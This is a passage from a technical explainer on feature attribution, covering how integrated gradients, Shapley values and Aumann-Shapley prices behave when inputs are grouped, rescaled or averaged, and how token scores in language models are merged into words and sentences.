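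A nonlinear change of coordinates, however, can change the scores that integrated gradients give. Suppose a database stores w = u² instead of u, so that the model becomes F = w·y. The output is still 1, but integrated gradients now give w only ½. The score changes because a straight line in w and y is a curve in u and y, along which u rises faster at first, so the gradients are integrated along a different path. The Shapley value of ½ stays the same, because it depends only on the two end values of u. An analyst choosing between the methods is therefore choosing between scores that are unaffected by splitting a quantity into parts that add up (integrated gradients) and scores that are unaffected by re-expressing a single input on another scale (Shapley values).

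### The Shapley value as the same integral

Shapley values are themselves integrated gradients, but of a different function. Game theorists call it the multilinear extension of the game, and Guillermo Owen introduced it in 1972. Give each unit i a probability pᵢ of being present, independently of the others. The extension M is the expected value of v:

M(p) = Σ v(S) · Π pᵢ · Π (1 − pⱼ)

The sum runs over all sets S, the first product over the units in S, and the second over the units outside it. With v(∅) = 0, this simplifies to the sum of all interaction terms, each multiplied by the probabilities of its members. Owen showed that

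φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂pᵢ (t, t, …, t) dt

The formula reproduces the equal split of interaction terms. A term on k units appears in M as Δ·p₁·p₂·…·pₖ. Its derivative with respect to any one of these p's is Δ·tᵏ⁻¹ when they all equal t, and this integrates to Δ/k as t goes from 0 to 1.

So why does regrouping change Shapley values? The integral itself is as consistent as before, but merging units replaces M with another function. After the split of u,

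M = ¼·pₐ·p_y + ¼·p_b·p_y + ½·pₐ·p_b·p_y

If a and b are merged, they share one probability, p. M becomes ½·p·p_y + ½·p²·p_y, and the integrated gradient for p is 7/12, the sum of the separate scores for a and b. But p² is the probability that two independent units are both present, whereas a merged block is present or absent as a whole, with probability p. Giménez and Puente (2017), in *A New Procedure to Calculate the Owen Value*, therefore replace every higher power of a block's probability with the first power. M then reduces to p·p_y, and the block's score is ½.

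The same step explains why Banzhaf values add up for pairs but not for larger groups. Banzhaf values are the gradients of M at the point where every probability is ½. The slope of p² at that point is 1, the same as the slope of p, so merging two units doesn't change their total. The slope of p³ there is ¾, so merging three units can change it.

For some models, M and F are essentially the same function. A product of different inputs, such as x₁·x₂·x₃, is linear in each of them, so its integrated gradients equal its Shapley values with fixed reference values. At (1, 1, 1), the integrated gradients of x₁ and x₂ again sum to ⅔, but merging the two into one input gives a Shapley value of ½. Summing integrated gradients therefore does not generally give the merged-group value.

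### Aumann-Shapley prices

Economists used this integral decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. When one organization produces several goods, it needs a way to divide the total cost among them. If F(q) is the cost of producing the quantities q, the Aumann-Shapley price of good i is

Pᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂qᵢ (tq) dt

The Aumann-Shapley price of a good is its average marginal cost as production of all goods grows in proportion from zero. Multiplying this price by the quantity produced gives the good's integrated gradient with a baseline of zero. The name comes from Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's work on games with infinitely many players, each of them negligible.

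*The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) traces the first proposal for such prices to Billera, Heath and Raanan, who wanted to set telephone rates. Cornell University adopted these prices for its internal telephone billing. Billera and Heath then proved in *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982) that exactly one procedure has four desirable properties, and Mirman and Tauman independently proved a similar result.

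Two of the requirements that Samet and Tauman discuss concern grouping:

- Consistency: if red and blue cars affect cost only through the total number of cars, a red car, a blue car and a car must all have the same price.
- Aggregation: if a new good is a bundle of one unit each of two others, its price must be the sum of their prices.

Consistency covers splitting u into a and b, and aggregation covers merging inputs. For example, x₁ and x₂ in the three-way product can be merged into a single input s that scales both together, so the model becomes s²·x₃. Integrated gradients then gives s a score of ⅔, the sum of the scores for x₁ and x₂.

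Researchers who study cost sharing also examine whether customers could lower their bills by splitting or merging their accounts. Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, give an example in which a customer who demands two units pays 4. If the same person registered as two customers with one unit each, each would pay 5/3, for a total of about 3.33. If the split bills added up to more than 4, the two customers would gain by merging, so only a total of exactly 4 removes both incentives.

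A customer can still gain from splitting an account when their own total bill stays the same. In a second example from Bahel and Trudeau, that customer's total stays at 4, but the split lowers another customer's bill from 2 to 1, so the two could agree to split the account and share the saving. A stronger condition requires everyone else's bill to stay the same too. For feature attributions, this means that storing income as one column or two affects neither the total for income nor the score for age.

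*Aumann-Shapley Pricing* (Sprumont, 2004) studies goods that come in whole units. The Aumann-Shapley method treats every unit of every good as a separate player, computes the Shapley value, and charges each customer for the units they demand. Sprumont proved that it is the only method with three properties: when two costs are added together, the charges for them add too; demand that never affects the cost is charged nothing; and customers have no reason to merge or split their demands.

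Ordinary Shapley values can reward players for splitting or merging. *Mechanism Design in Max-Flows* (2025) treats the links of a network as players who share the value of the flow they carry. In one example, a link with a Shapley value of 1/30 splits into two parallel links worth 1/42 each, which raises its total to 1/21. In another, two links worth 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, merge into one worth 1/2.

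Knudsen and Østerdal proved that no efficient rule that ignores names can preserve the sum under every merger. Their theorem covers rules that use only v, the outputs with each unit fully present or absent. Integrated gradients also use the outputs in between, so the theorem doesn't contradict these results. For example, with a zero reference, u·y and u²·y have the same v at the input (1, 1), but u gets ½ in the first and ⅔ in the second.

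### What a consistent sum doesn't measure

A total can stay the same however the features are grouped and still be a poor estimate of a group's effect. In the u²y example, u has a score of 2/3, but its solo effect is 0 and its removal effect is 1.

The score needn't even lie between the solo effect and the removal effect. Consider F = 12u(1 − u)y at (1, 1), again with a baseline of zero. The output is 0 whenever u is 0 or 1, so the solo effect, the removal effect and the Shapley value of each input are all 0. Integrated gradients give u a score of −2 and y a score of +2. These scores reflect real behaviour of the model, but only where u is strictly between its baseline and actual values.

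Those intermediate points can also be meaningless. The earlier pair of models, X·Za and X·Za·(1 − Zb), give the same output on every possible row. On the straight path from category b to category a, a row belongs partly to both categories, and the models differ there. The columns of Z together get ½ in the first model and ⅔ in the second, the same as their summed Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues object that Shapley calculations use combinations of baseline and actual values unlike anything in training, and the same objection can apply to points on a straight path.

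### Baselines and paths

Like Shapley values, the attributions depend on the baseline. For u²y at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 1) gives u the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero score and conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image. A near-zero score isn't enough, because tiny, deliberate changes to a photograph can also produce one for some label. If that altered photograph were the baseline, its artefacts would appear in the attributions.

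Other paths between the same endpoints also satisfy completeness. If u and y move to 1 one at a time, whichever moves last gets all the attribution. Averaging the attributions over the two orders gives the Shapley values. Splitting u into a and b adds paths on which y moves between a and b, but the straight path stays the same.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averages over several paths can also have this property, so the result doesn't rule out Shapley values. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line, while Shapley values give ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

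### Numerical error and plain gradients

Software replaces the integral with an average of gradients at m points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is too far off. For u²y, taking the gradient at the end of each step, as they do, gives a total of 1.076 with 20 steps and 1.005 with 300. Taking it at the middle of each step gives 0.9994 with 20 steps.

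*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that any shortfall or excess in the total is exactly the numerical integration error. But individual scores can be wrong even when the total is correct. For x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1), 20 steps with the same end-of-step rule give scores of 1.05 and −1.05 instead of 1 and −1. The errors cancel, so the check passes although each score is off by 5%. An analyst who reports a group's score should check that it converges as m increases.

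With a single step, the end-of-step rule multiplies the gradient at the input by the distance from the baseline. If the baseline is zero, this is the common shortcut of gradient times input. For u²y it gives 2 to u and 1 to y, a total of 3, although the output changed by only 1. It still passes the splitting test, because a and b get 1 each, which adds up to u's 2.

A theorem by Samet and Tauman shows how both can be true. It assumes consistency and three other axioms: prices don't depend on units of measurement, the prices for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the prices for each, and prices are never negative if producing more never lowers the cost. The pricing rules that satisfy all four are exactly the weighted averages of marginal costs along the straight line. Putting all the weight on the endpoint gives marginal-cost prices, the economists' version of the plain gradient.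 Only equal weights along the whole line make the charges always add up to the total cost.

The shortcut, gradient times input, does add up for some models. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (2019) notes that gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values are all the same for a linear model and a zero baseline. But the shortcut can miss an effect entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input attributes 0 to x, whereas integrated gradients attribute the full 1.

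## Signs, output scales and averages

Shapley values and integrated gradients add up exactly, but only on the output scale used to compute them. The scores may no longer add up if an analyst converts them to another scale, takes their absolute values, averages them over a dataset, or shows them as percentages.

### Log-odds and probability

Many models that predict a yes-or-no outcome first compute its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and then convert this to the probability p. A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 0.50. According to the SHAP documentation, the raw output of a yes-or-no classifier in XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, is on the log-odds scale.

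Suppose a model starts at log-odds 0 and two inputs contribute +2 each:

| Inputs present | Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| one | 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| both | 4 | 54.6 | 0.98 |

The first contribution raises the probability by 0.38 and the second by only 0.10, so a score of +2 doesn't always change the probability by the same amount, although it always multiplies the odds by 7.4.

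Shapley values computed on the probability scale give each input the average of 0.38 and 0.10, or 0.24. These values add up to the rise of 0.48, but they come from a different value function v. The two inputs don't interact on the log-odds scale, but they have an interaction term of −0.28 on the probability scale because the curve flattens as it approaches 1.

The output scale also affects groups. If a third input also contributes +2, any pair's summed score and merged value are both 4 on log-odds. On probability, the summed score is 0.33 and the merged value is 0.30. A logistic regression's columns therefore add up exactly on log-odds but may not when an analyst explains its probabilities.

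Log-odds are the natural scale for adding evidence. The naive Bayes classifier, for example, treats inputs as independent within each class, so each input multiplies the odds by its own factor and adds its own amount to the log-odds. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that, for a weighted version of this classifier, these amounts equal the Shapley values up to a shift that is the same for every individual. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) also recommends explaining log-odds, and treats the fact that probabilities are not additive as an inherent limit of additive explanations for classifiers.

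People understand probabilities more easily than log-odds. If a reader needs to know how many percentage points a group of inputs contributed, the analyst should compute the group's score on the probability scale, not convert its log-odds score. As a compromise, SHAP's decision plot adds the scores in log-odds and can label the running total with probabilities. Each label is correct, but the change in probability at each step depends on the order of the inputs.

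The log-odds and probability scales also have different baselines. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example in which the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability. The average log-odds are 2, which convert to a probability of 0.88. But the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. In this example, an analyst who converted the average log-odds to a probability and labeled it "the average prediction" would overstate the average by 14 percentage points.

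Even on the right scale, the scores may not add up to the displayed prediction, because it can include adjustments that they leave out. DataRobot's *SHAP reference* lists fixed offsets and caps among the causes. If a model replaces negative predictions with 0 and its inputs' scores add up to −3, the total will appear to be off by 3.

### Rescaling scores to probability

A common shortcut multiplies all the log-odds scores by one factor, chosen so that they add up to the change in probability. A comment in SHAP's GitHub repository suggests this as an approximation. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) use a more general version to pass scores back through a chain of models.

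Suppose two inputs contribute +3 and −1 to the log-odds, which start at 0. The log-odds rise by 2 and the probability rises by 0.38. Dividing 0.38 by 2 gives a factor of 0.19, and multiplying each contribution by this factor gives rescaled scores of 0.57 and −0.19. The exact Shapley values on the probability scale are 0.53 and −0.15, which also add up to 0.38.

The shortcut fails when contributions cancel. With contributions of +3 and −3, neither the log-odds nor the probability changes, and the factor is 0/0. The published rule sets such a ratio to 0, so both inputs score 0, although their exact scores on probability are +0.45 and −0.45. If the second contribution is −2.99 instead, the factor is about ¼ and the rescaled scores are about +0.75 and −0.75. Chen, Lundberg and Lee average over many reference rows, which should reduce the problem, since exact cancellation against every row is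 unlikely.

### When positive and negative scores cancel

A group whose members score +3 and −3 sums to 0, the same as a group the model doesn't use. Whether an analyst should report more than the sum depends on what the members are.

A group's net score is enough when its members have no separate meaning for the reader. For instance, how a score is split among one-hot columns can depend on rows that never occur. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a borrower's credit limit, balance and utilization as one block, because utilization is the balance divided by the limit and changing one field alone would create an impossible record. A high balance might raise the predicted risk and a high limit might lower it, but together they describe one fact about the borrower.

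When each feature in a group could be a reason by itself, the reader needs the positive and negative parts as well as the net. If "credit history" combines recent missed payments (+3) with a long record (−3), a net score of 0 doesn't show that the missed payments counted against the applicant. The report can show "+3 and −3, net 0" in the same space. The parts alone are useful to an auditor looking for groups that a model uses heavily, since ranking by the net could put such a group at the bottom of the list.

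The positive and negative parts of a group's score depend on whether the analyst separates the signs by feature or by column, but the net does not. Suppose a group has two features with scores of +5 and −2, and the first feature consists of two columns with scores of +9 and −4. The parts are +5 and −2 by feature, but +9 and −6 by column. The net is +3 either way. A chart of positive and negative parts should therefore have a label showing which level it uses.

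Pieces can also cancel within a single input's score. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. If the inputs are independent and average zero, the score of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂, its own effect plus half of the interaction. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the two pieces are +1 and −1, so x₁ scores 0. Plotting the pieces separately is one remedy. The stacked bar chart in shapiq, a library for computing interactions, adds up the positive and negative pieces of each input's score separately.

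### Averages over a dataset

To describe a model's behaviour as a whole, analysts often average the absolute values of each feature's scores over many rows. The SHAP bar plot shows this mean absolute attribution, which *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) describes as a heuristic use of SHAP. Unlike the scores for a single row, these averages don't add:

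| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Feature B | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| A and B, summed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two averages gives the group an importance of 2, although its summed score is 0 on both rows. The correct order is to add the members' scores within each row, take the absolute value, then average over rows. Since |a + b| is never more than |a| + |b|, adding the averages never understates the group's importance, and it overstates it whenever members have opposite signs on the same row.

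Some researchers report importance by group. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) collects examples from science journals, including a study of access to safe drinking water that gives a mean absolute SHAP value for each of five groups of features. Taking absolute values before adding the scores, instead of after, measures something different. Chen, Lundberg and Lee, for example, display images by adding the absolute scores of each pixel's three colour channels. A pixel with channel scores of +3, −3 and 0 then gets 6, which measures activity in its channels rather than its net effect of 0.

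Averaging signed scores preserves the sum, but the result is often useless. In a linear model with the average as its baseline, every input's signed scores average to zero over the data. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) avoids this by explaining a different output, the probability that the model gives to the correct label. An input's average score is then its share of the accuracy the model would have if it picked labels at random according to its own probabilities, and these shares add up.

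Another option is the root mean square, which squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root. *CIMLA* (2023) prefers it because, for a linear model with independent inputs scaled to unit variance, each input's root mean square equals the absolute value of its coefficient. Root mean squares don't add across features either. If two features have uncorrelated scores that average zero, with root mean squares of 3 and 4, their summed score has a root mean square of 5 rather than 7.

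A single average also hides how a feature's effects are spread over the data. The documentation for SHAP's beeswarm plot notes that ordering features by mean absolute value emphasizes broad average impact over rare but large effects. A feature that scores 50 on 1% of rows and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.5, so it ranks below one that scores 1 on every row.

Changing the output scale can also reverse a ranking. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that equal changes in log-odds do not produce equal changes in probability. Suppose the baseline is log-odds 0, feature A contributes +2 on a first row where another feature contributes +6, and feature B alone contributes +1.5 on a second row. In log-odds, the mean absolute attribution over the two rows is 1 for A and 0.75 for B. In probability, it is 0.10 for A and 0.16 for B, because the other feature alone brings the first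 row's probability close to 1.

### Discarding features with small averages

*RoSHAP* (2026) describes ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value and keeping the top ones as a typical way to select features. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, with the marginal value function, even a score of exactly 0 on every real row does not show that a model can do without a feature, so a small average does not show it either. In their main example, a function on a ring-shaped set of points depends on both inputs, but one input scores 0 everywhere on the ring.

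A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a dataset has four equally common rows, and the model gives these outputs, with brackets around combinations that never occur:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −2 | (−2) | (14) |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | (−7) |
| x₁ = 2 | (0) | (0) | 0 |

The model's output depends on x₁, since changing x₁ from 0 to 1 while x₂ stays at 0 changes the output from −2 to 1. The average output over the data is 0. For the row (0, 0), if x₁ is added first, the expected output becomes ½ × (−2) + ¼ × (−2) + ¼ × 14 = 2, a change of +2. This change depends on the output of 14, which belongs to an impossible row. If x₂ is added first, the expected output stays at 0, and adding x₁ then changes it to −2. The two changes average to 0, so x₁ gets a score of 0 even though it affects the output. The same cancellation gives x₁ a score of 0 on the other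 three rows.

To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the scores, then using the shuffled rows both as the rows to explain and as the source of values for missing inputs. The average then includes combinations of values that never occurred in the original data. In the example, x₁ scores 8 at (0, 2) and −4 at (1, 2), and its mean absolute score rises from 0 to 1.

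They prove that a feature scores 0 on every combination that shuffling can produce if and only if the model doesn't depend on it anywhere in that set. They also prove that if a model has d inputs and its outputs lie between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar bound, with an extra error term, holds for KernelSHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values by regression, even when its estimates aren't close to the true values.

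The bound is loose for models with many inputs. Always predicting ½ has a squared error of at most ¼, so with 50 inputs the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.0001. The bound also applies only to the error on shuffled data. If two inputs always match and each has 100 equally common values, real rows make up 1% of the shuffled ones, and the error on real rows could be 100 times the bound.

A large average also doesn't show that a feature is necessary. If two columns are identical, a model may rely entirely on one of them, which then gets a high score even though a retrained model could use the other. *MinShap* (2026) distinguishes attribution, which measures how much a feature contributes, from selection, which depends on whether the feature is redundant given the rest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend their repaired scores as a first choice for eliminating features, because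 better methods exist. They also note that scientists mostly use the averages to pick features for closer study, which is less risky than deleting the others.

### Percentages and top-ten lists

Analysts can turn scores into percentages by dividing either by the net total or by the total of the absolute values:

| Feature | Score | Share of net total | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | 300% | 50% |
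| B | −5 | −250% | 42% |
| C | +1 | 50% | 8% |

Shares of the net total preserve completeness, and a group's share is the sum of its members' shares. But they become huge when the net total is close to zero, and they reverse sign when it is negative. Shares of the absolute total stay between 0% and 100%, but they lose the signs and depend on the grouping. If A and B become one group with a score of +1, C's share rises from 8% to 50% although its score hasn't changed. Either way, the analyst should print the actual change in the output next to the percentages, because 50% of a tiny change looks the same as 50% of a large one.

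Overlapping groups need a different kind of rescaling. Chen, Lundberg and Lee add up gene scores over biological pathways, and a gene can belong to several pathways. Suppose two genes score 4 and 2, one pathway contains both, and another contains only the second. The pathway sums are 6 and 2, for a total of 8, but the output changed by 6. Multiplying both sums by ¾ restores the total, but neither pathway's score is then the sum of its genes' scores. Chen, Lundberg and Lee normalize for this double counting and put genes that belong to no pathway into a residual group.

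Showing only the largest scores drops part of the total. SHAP's beeswarm plot shows ten features by default. If the ten largest of 100 scores are +0.4 each and the other 90 are −0.1 each, the visible scores add up to +4 while the full total is −5. A reader could conclude from the chart that the prediction is above the baseline when it is well below. The bar plot in shapiq adds the omitted features into one bar, labelled "Sum of N other features". For a single prediction this restores completeness, though scores of opposite sign can still cancel inside the bar. For mean absolute values, such a bar gives only an upper limit on the importance of the omitted features as a group.

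Grouping should come before truncation. A category stored in 20 columns that score 0.2 each has a total of 4, but none of its columns would appear in a list that leaves out scores below 0.5.

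## From tokens to words, sentences and documents

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It replaces every token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a gradient method produces one score for each number. A reader wants one score for a word, a sentence or a document, so software has to merge the scores several times.

In their paper on *Inseq*, a library for explaining text generation, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) call merging attribution scores fundamental but often overlooked. Their example is the word "Explanation", which a model may split into two tokens, "Expl" and "anation". If each token's embedding has 512 numbers and each number gets a score, the word has 1,024 scores.

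### From embedding coordinates to a token

Gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply a gradient by a coordinate's difference from the baseline. The resulting scores are signed and on the same scale as the output, and adding them over a token's coordinates preserves their total.

A common alternative is the L2 norm, which squares the scores, adds them and takes the square root. Here are three tokens with two coordinates each:

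| Token | Coordinate scores | Sum | Norm | Share of all norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, −2 | +1 | 3.61 | 56% |
| B | +1, +1 | +2 | 1.41 | 22% |
| C | −1, −1 | −2 | 1.41 | 22% |

The sums add up to +1, the same total as the six coordinate scores. The norms drop the signs, so B and C look alike even though they push the output in opposite directions. A has half of B's effect but more than twice B's norm, because A's two large scores mostly cancel in the sum.

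The norm of these products also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose a token's gradient is (1, 1) and its difference from the baseline is (1, −1). The products are 1 and −1, so their sum is 0 and their norm is 1.41. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 0) and the difference becomes (0, −1.41). Both products are now 0, so the norm drops to 0 while the sum stays at 0.

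For plain gradients, the norm is a better choice than the sum. A gradient that hasn't been multiplied by a distance is a rate of change, and the sum of its coordinates has no clear meaning. The norm is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves, and rotating the axes doesn't affect it.

In its tutorial, Inseq takes the norm by default for a gradient-based method, then rescales the scores for each generated token to add up to 1. This total comes from the rescaling and doesn't show completeness, because it would be 1 even if the input had no net effect on the output.

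Sarti and colleagues used norms in an experiment on gender bias. A model translated sentences about 49 occupations into English from Turkish, whose pronoun *o* has no gender. They compared each occupation's score with how far its US workforce is from an even split of men and women. The correlation was significant for plain gradients (0.25) and gradient times input (0.22), but not for integrated gradients (0.09). They used enough steps for the integrated gradients to converge to within 0.05, which keeps the total of the attributions accurate, but taking the norm discards that total. The comparison doesn't show how integrated gradients would have done if the attributions had been summed instead.

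### From fragments to a word

The next merge combines the fragments of a word. Inseq's *aggregation functions* (2023) offer several rules, which give very different results for three fragments with scores of 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1:

| Rule | Score of the word |
|---|---|
| Sum | −0.3 |
| Mean | −0.1 |
| Largest score | +0.3 |
| Largest absolute score, with its sign | −0.7 |
| Norm | 0.77 |

By default, Inseq keeps the largest absolute score, and its documentation uses these three numbers as the example. This rule picks out the most influential fragment but leaves out the +0.4 that the other two together contribute.

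The default rule also penalizes words that the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits into many fragments. Suppose a name scores 0.4 as a single token, or 0.1 on each of four fragments. The sum is 0.4 either way, but the default rule gives the split name only 0.1. Rare names and technical terms often have several fragments, so this alone could lower their ranking. In the Turkish experiment, Sarti and colleagues used only the first token of longer occupation terms, such as *bilim insanı* (scientist).

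If every merge is a sum, the order of the merges doesn't matter. Suppose a word has two fragments, one with coordinate scores of 3 and 1 and the other with −2 and 2. The word's sum is 4 whether we start with coordinates or with fragments. If we instead take the largest absolute score over fragments and the sum over coordinates, starting with coordinates gives 4 and starting with fragments gives 3 + 2 = 5. An analyst who combines different rules to get a word score should therefore state the order in which they were applied.

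### Why fragments make poor players

Shapley values and other methods that remove parts of the input have a further problem with word fragments, because the model has to process what remains. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes tools for this in Captum, an open-source explanation library. The paper gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer can break into "_sp" and "ending", where the underscore stands for the space before the word.

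If "spending" is split into "_sp" and "ending", where "_" marks the space, deleting "_sp" turns "Government spending fell" into "Governmentending fell". Retokenizing this text may also split "Government" differently, so the deletion can affect a word that was supposed to stay. It also moves all later tokens to earlier positions, which can change the output by itself. Replacing the fragment with a mask symbol keeps the positions, but half a word next to a mask is rare in the model's training data. Masking "-ing" in "it is raining" produces "it is rain" followed by a blank, and the output for that text may be a poor measure of what "-ing" contributes.

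A Shapley calculation over tokens relies heavily on texts in which some words are only partly present. In a sentence of ten words, each split into two tokens, only one in 1,024 subsets of the tokens keeps every word either whole or absent.

The number of fragments can also change a word's share of the credit. If an effect requires two words, one split into two fragments and the other a single token, the gap formula gives the split word ⅔ of the effect when its fragments' scores are added and ½ when the fragments are merged into one unit. So a word may look more important than its partner only because the tokenizer split it.

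Making the word a single player solves these problems. Captum lets the user choose tokens, words, phrases or sentences as the units, and group several units under one mask so that they get one score. In the main example, the prompt says that Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL, and is a lawyer, and it lists his personal interests. The user marks the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as five features and supplies Sarah, Seattle, WA, doctor and Her as replacements.

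Replacing whole words can still produce nonsensical text. Five features have 32 combinations, and only eight have both a matching city and state and a matching name and pronoun. The others include "Palm Coast, WA", which is like a row with two categories at once. Miglani and colleagues suggest treating city and state as one feature, and name and pronoun as another. The choice of replacement also determines what the scores mean. If Seattle replaces Palm Coast, the city's score measures the effect of Palm Coast compared with Seattle, rather than the effect of naming a city at all.

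### Sum or mean for a sentence

Suppose every token in a 40-token sentence scores 0.05, and every token in a 4-token sentence scores 0.3. The long sentence has the higher sum, 2.0 to 1.2, but the lower mean, 0.05 to 0.3.

The sum of a sentence's token scores is its part of the total, and adding words that contribute nothing doesn't change it. If we add four tokens with a score of 0 to the short sentence, its sum stays at 1.2 but its mean halves to 0.15. Means also can't be added across sentences to get the mean of the whole text. The two original sentences together have a sum of 3.2 and a mean of 0.073, and this mean is neither the sum nor the average of their separate means.

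Using the mean instead of the sum is easiest to justify when token scores can't be negative, as with norms or attention weights. Every filler word then adds a little to the sum, so a long sentence can score high without containing a relevant word. Dividing by length removes this advantage, but it can also hide one decisive word. If a date scores 2 in a 40-token sentence and every other token scores 0, the mean is only 0.05.

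In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) score all the tokens before each generated token, then average these scores for each pair of sentences. They set negative averages to zero and rescale the rest so that the scores explaining a generated sentence add up to 1. If the two sentences in our example were the only ones, the long one would get 14% and the short one 86%. Using sums instead of averages would give them 62.5% and 37.5%.

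Walker and Ewetz average gradient and attention scores over the tokens in each sentence. For methods based on removing text, they remove whole sentences and skip the averaging. The raw sentence scores from the two approaches are not directly comparable, because the first is an average per token and the second is a total effect.

They don't compare sums with means, but their experiments give reasons to use each. In one dataset, they add the distractor "Unrelated sentence." to maths problems. Sums could give these distractors low scores simply because they are short, so means are a fairer test of whether a method recognizes irrelevant text. But they also test the scores by deleting whole sentences, highest score first, and measuring how quickly the original output becomes improbable. The effect of deleting a sentence depends on everything in it, which is closer to what a sum is meant to measure.

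### Scoring larger units directly

An analyst can score larger units directly instead of merging token scores. Miglani and colleagues do this for a prompt that gives a model four example reviews and then asks it to classify a film review. Each example is one unit, and the baseline is the prompt without the examples. The examples' Shapley values for the answer "Positive" are −0.04, −0.28, −0.21 and −0.04. Their total, about −0.56, equals the effect of adding all four examples, because nothing else in the prompt varies.

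Longer documents have more units to score. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes MExGen, a coarse-to-fine method. It divides a text into sentences and scores them, then splits a few sentences into phrases or words and scores the new mixture of units. In a document of 100 sentences with 20 words each, splitting three sentences into words gives 157 units, compared with 2,000 if every sentence were split.

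MExGen can compute the scores in three ways, all of which need a number of model calls roughly proportional to the number of units:

- Leave-one-out removes or replaces one unit at a time, which gives its removal effect.
- L-SHAP changes a unit together with subsets of its neighbours and averages the unit's effects.
- C-LIME changes a few units at a time and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, using perhaps ten altered texts per unit.

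Because MExGen recalculates scores after each split, the phrases' scores needn't add up to their sentence's earlier score. With Owen values, they would. Working from coarse to fine can also miss important phrases. If one phrase raises the output by 3 and another in the same sentence lowers it by 3, the sentence may score 0, and splitting only high-scoring sentences would miss both phrases.

The SHAP library's default method for text, PartitionSHAP, also uses larger groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues couldn't find a paper that describes it, but report that it divides a long text into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score. Tokens may therefore have equal scores only because the method stopped dividing the text there, even if one word in the cluster matters far more than the others.

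Each method was scored by removing the tokens it ranked highest, up to 20% of the text, and measuring how much the output changed. Higher scores are better. With a small model that summarizes news articles, C-LIME and L-SHAP both scored 14.7 and PartitionSHAP scored 10.7. With a 20-billion-parameter model on the same articles, the gap was much smaller, with C-LIME at 21.3 and PartitionSHAP at 20.0. Leave-one-out scored 18.4, so using larger units was not enough by itself to beat PartitionSHAP.

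In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue for units smaller than a sentence. They describe ContextCite, a widely cited method, as fitting a linear model that gives each sentence of a context one score, which is too coarse for someone who wants to check a particular name, year or number. In their example, a model recommends a drug, and a single sentence might not provide the evidence a reader may need for both "migraine frequency" and "liver toxicity".

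TokenShapley gives each context token a Shapley value for one chosen token of the answer. Exact Shapley values for thousands of tokens would normally be impossible to compute, so Xiao and colleagues replace the language model's output with a vote:

1. For every token in the context, store a numerical summary of the text before it.
2. Summarize the text before the chosen answer token in the same way, and find the context positions with the most similar summaries.
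3. Let each of these positions vote for the token that comes next there, with closer matches counting for more.
4. Set v to 1 if the vote favours the answer token, and to 0 otherwise.

Xiao and colleagues report accuracy 11–23% higher than earlier methods on two benchmarks for finding the evidence behind parts of an answer. But the scores explain the vote, which may not reflect how the model produced its answer. A context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the answer token, so "twelve" in the context gets no credit when the model writes "12". The method is therefore good for finding text the model could have copied, but adding its scores over a sentence doesn't measure the sentence's effect on the model.

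### When two sentences state the same fact

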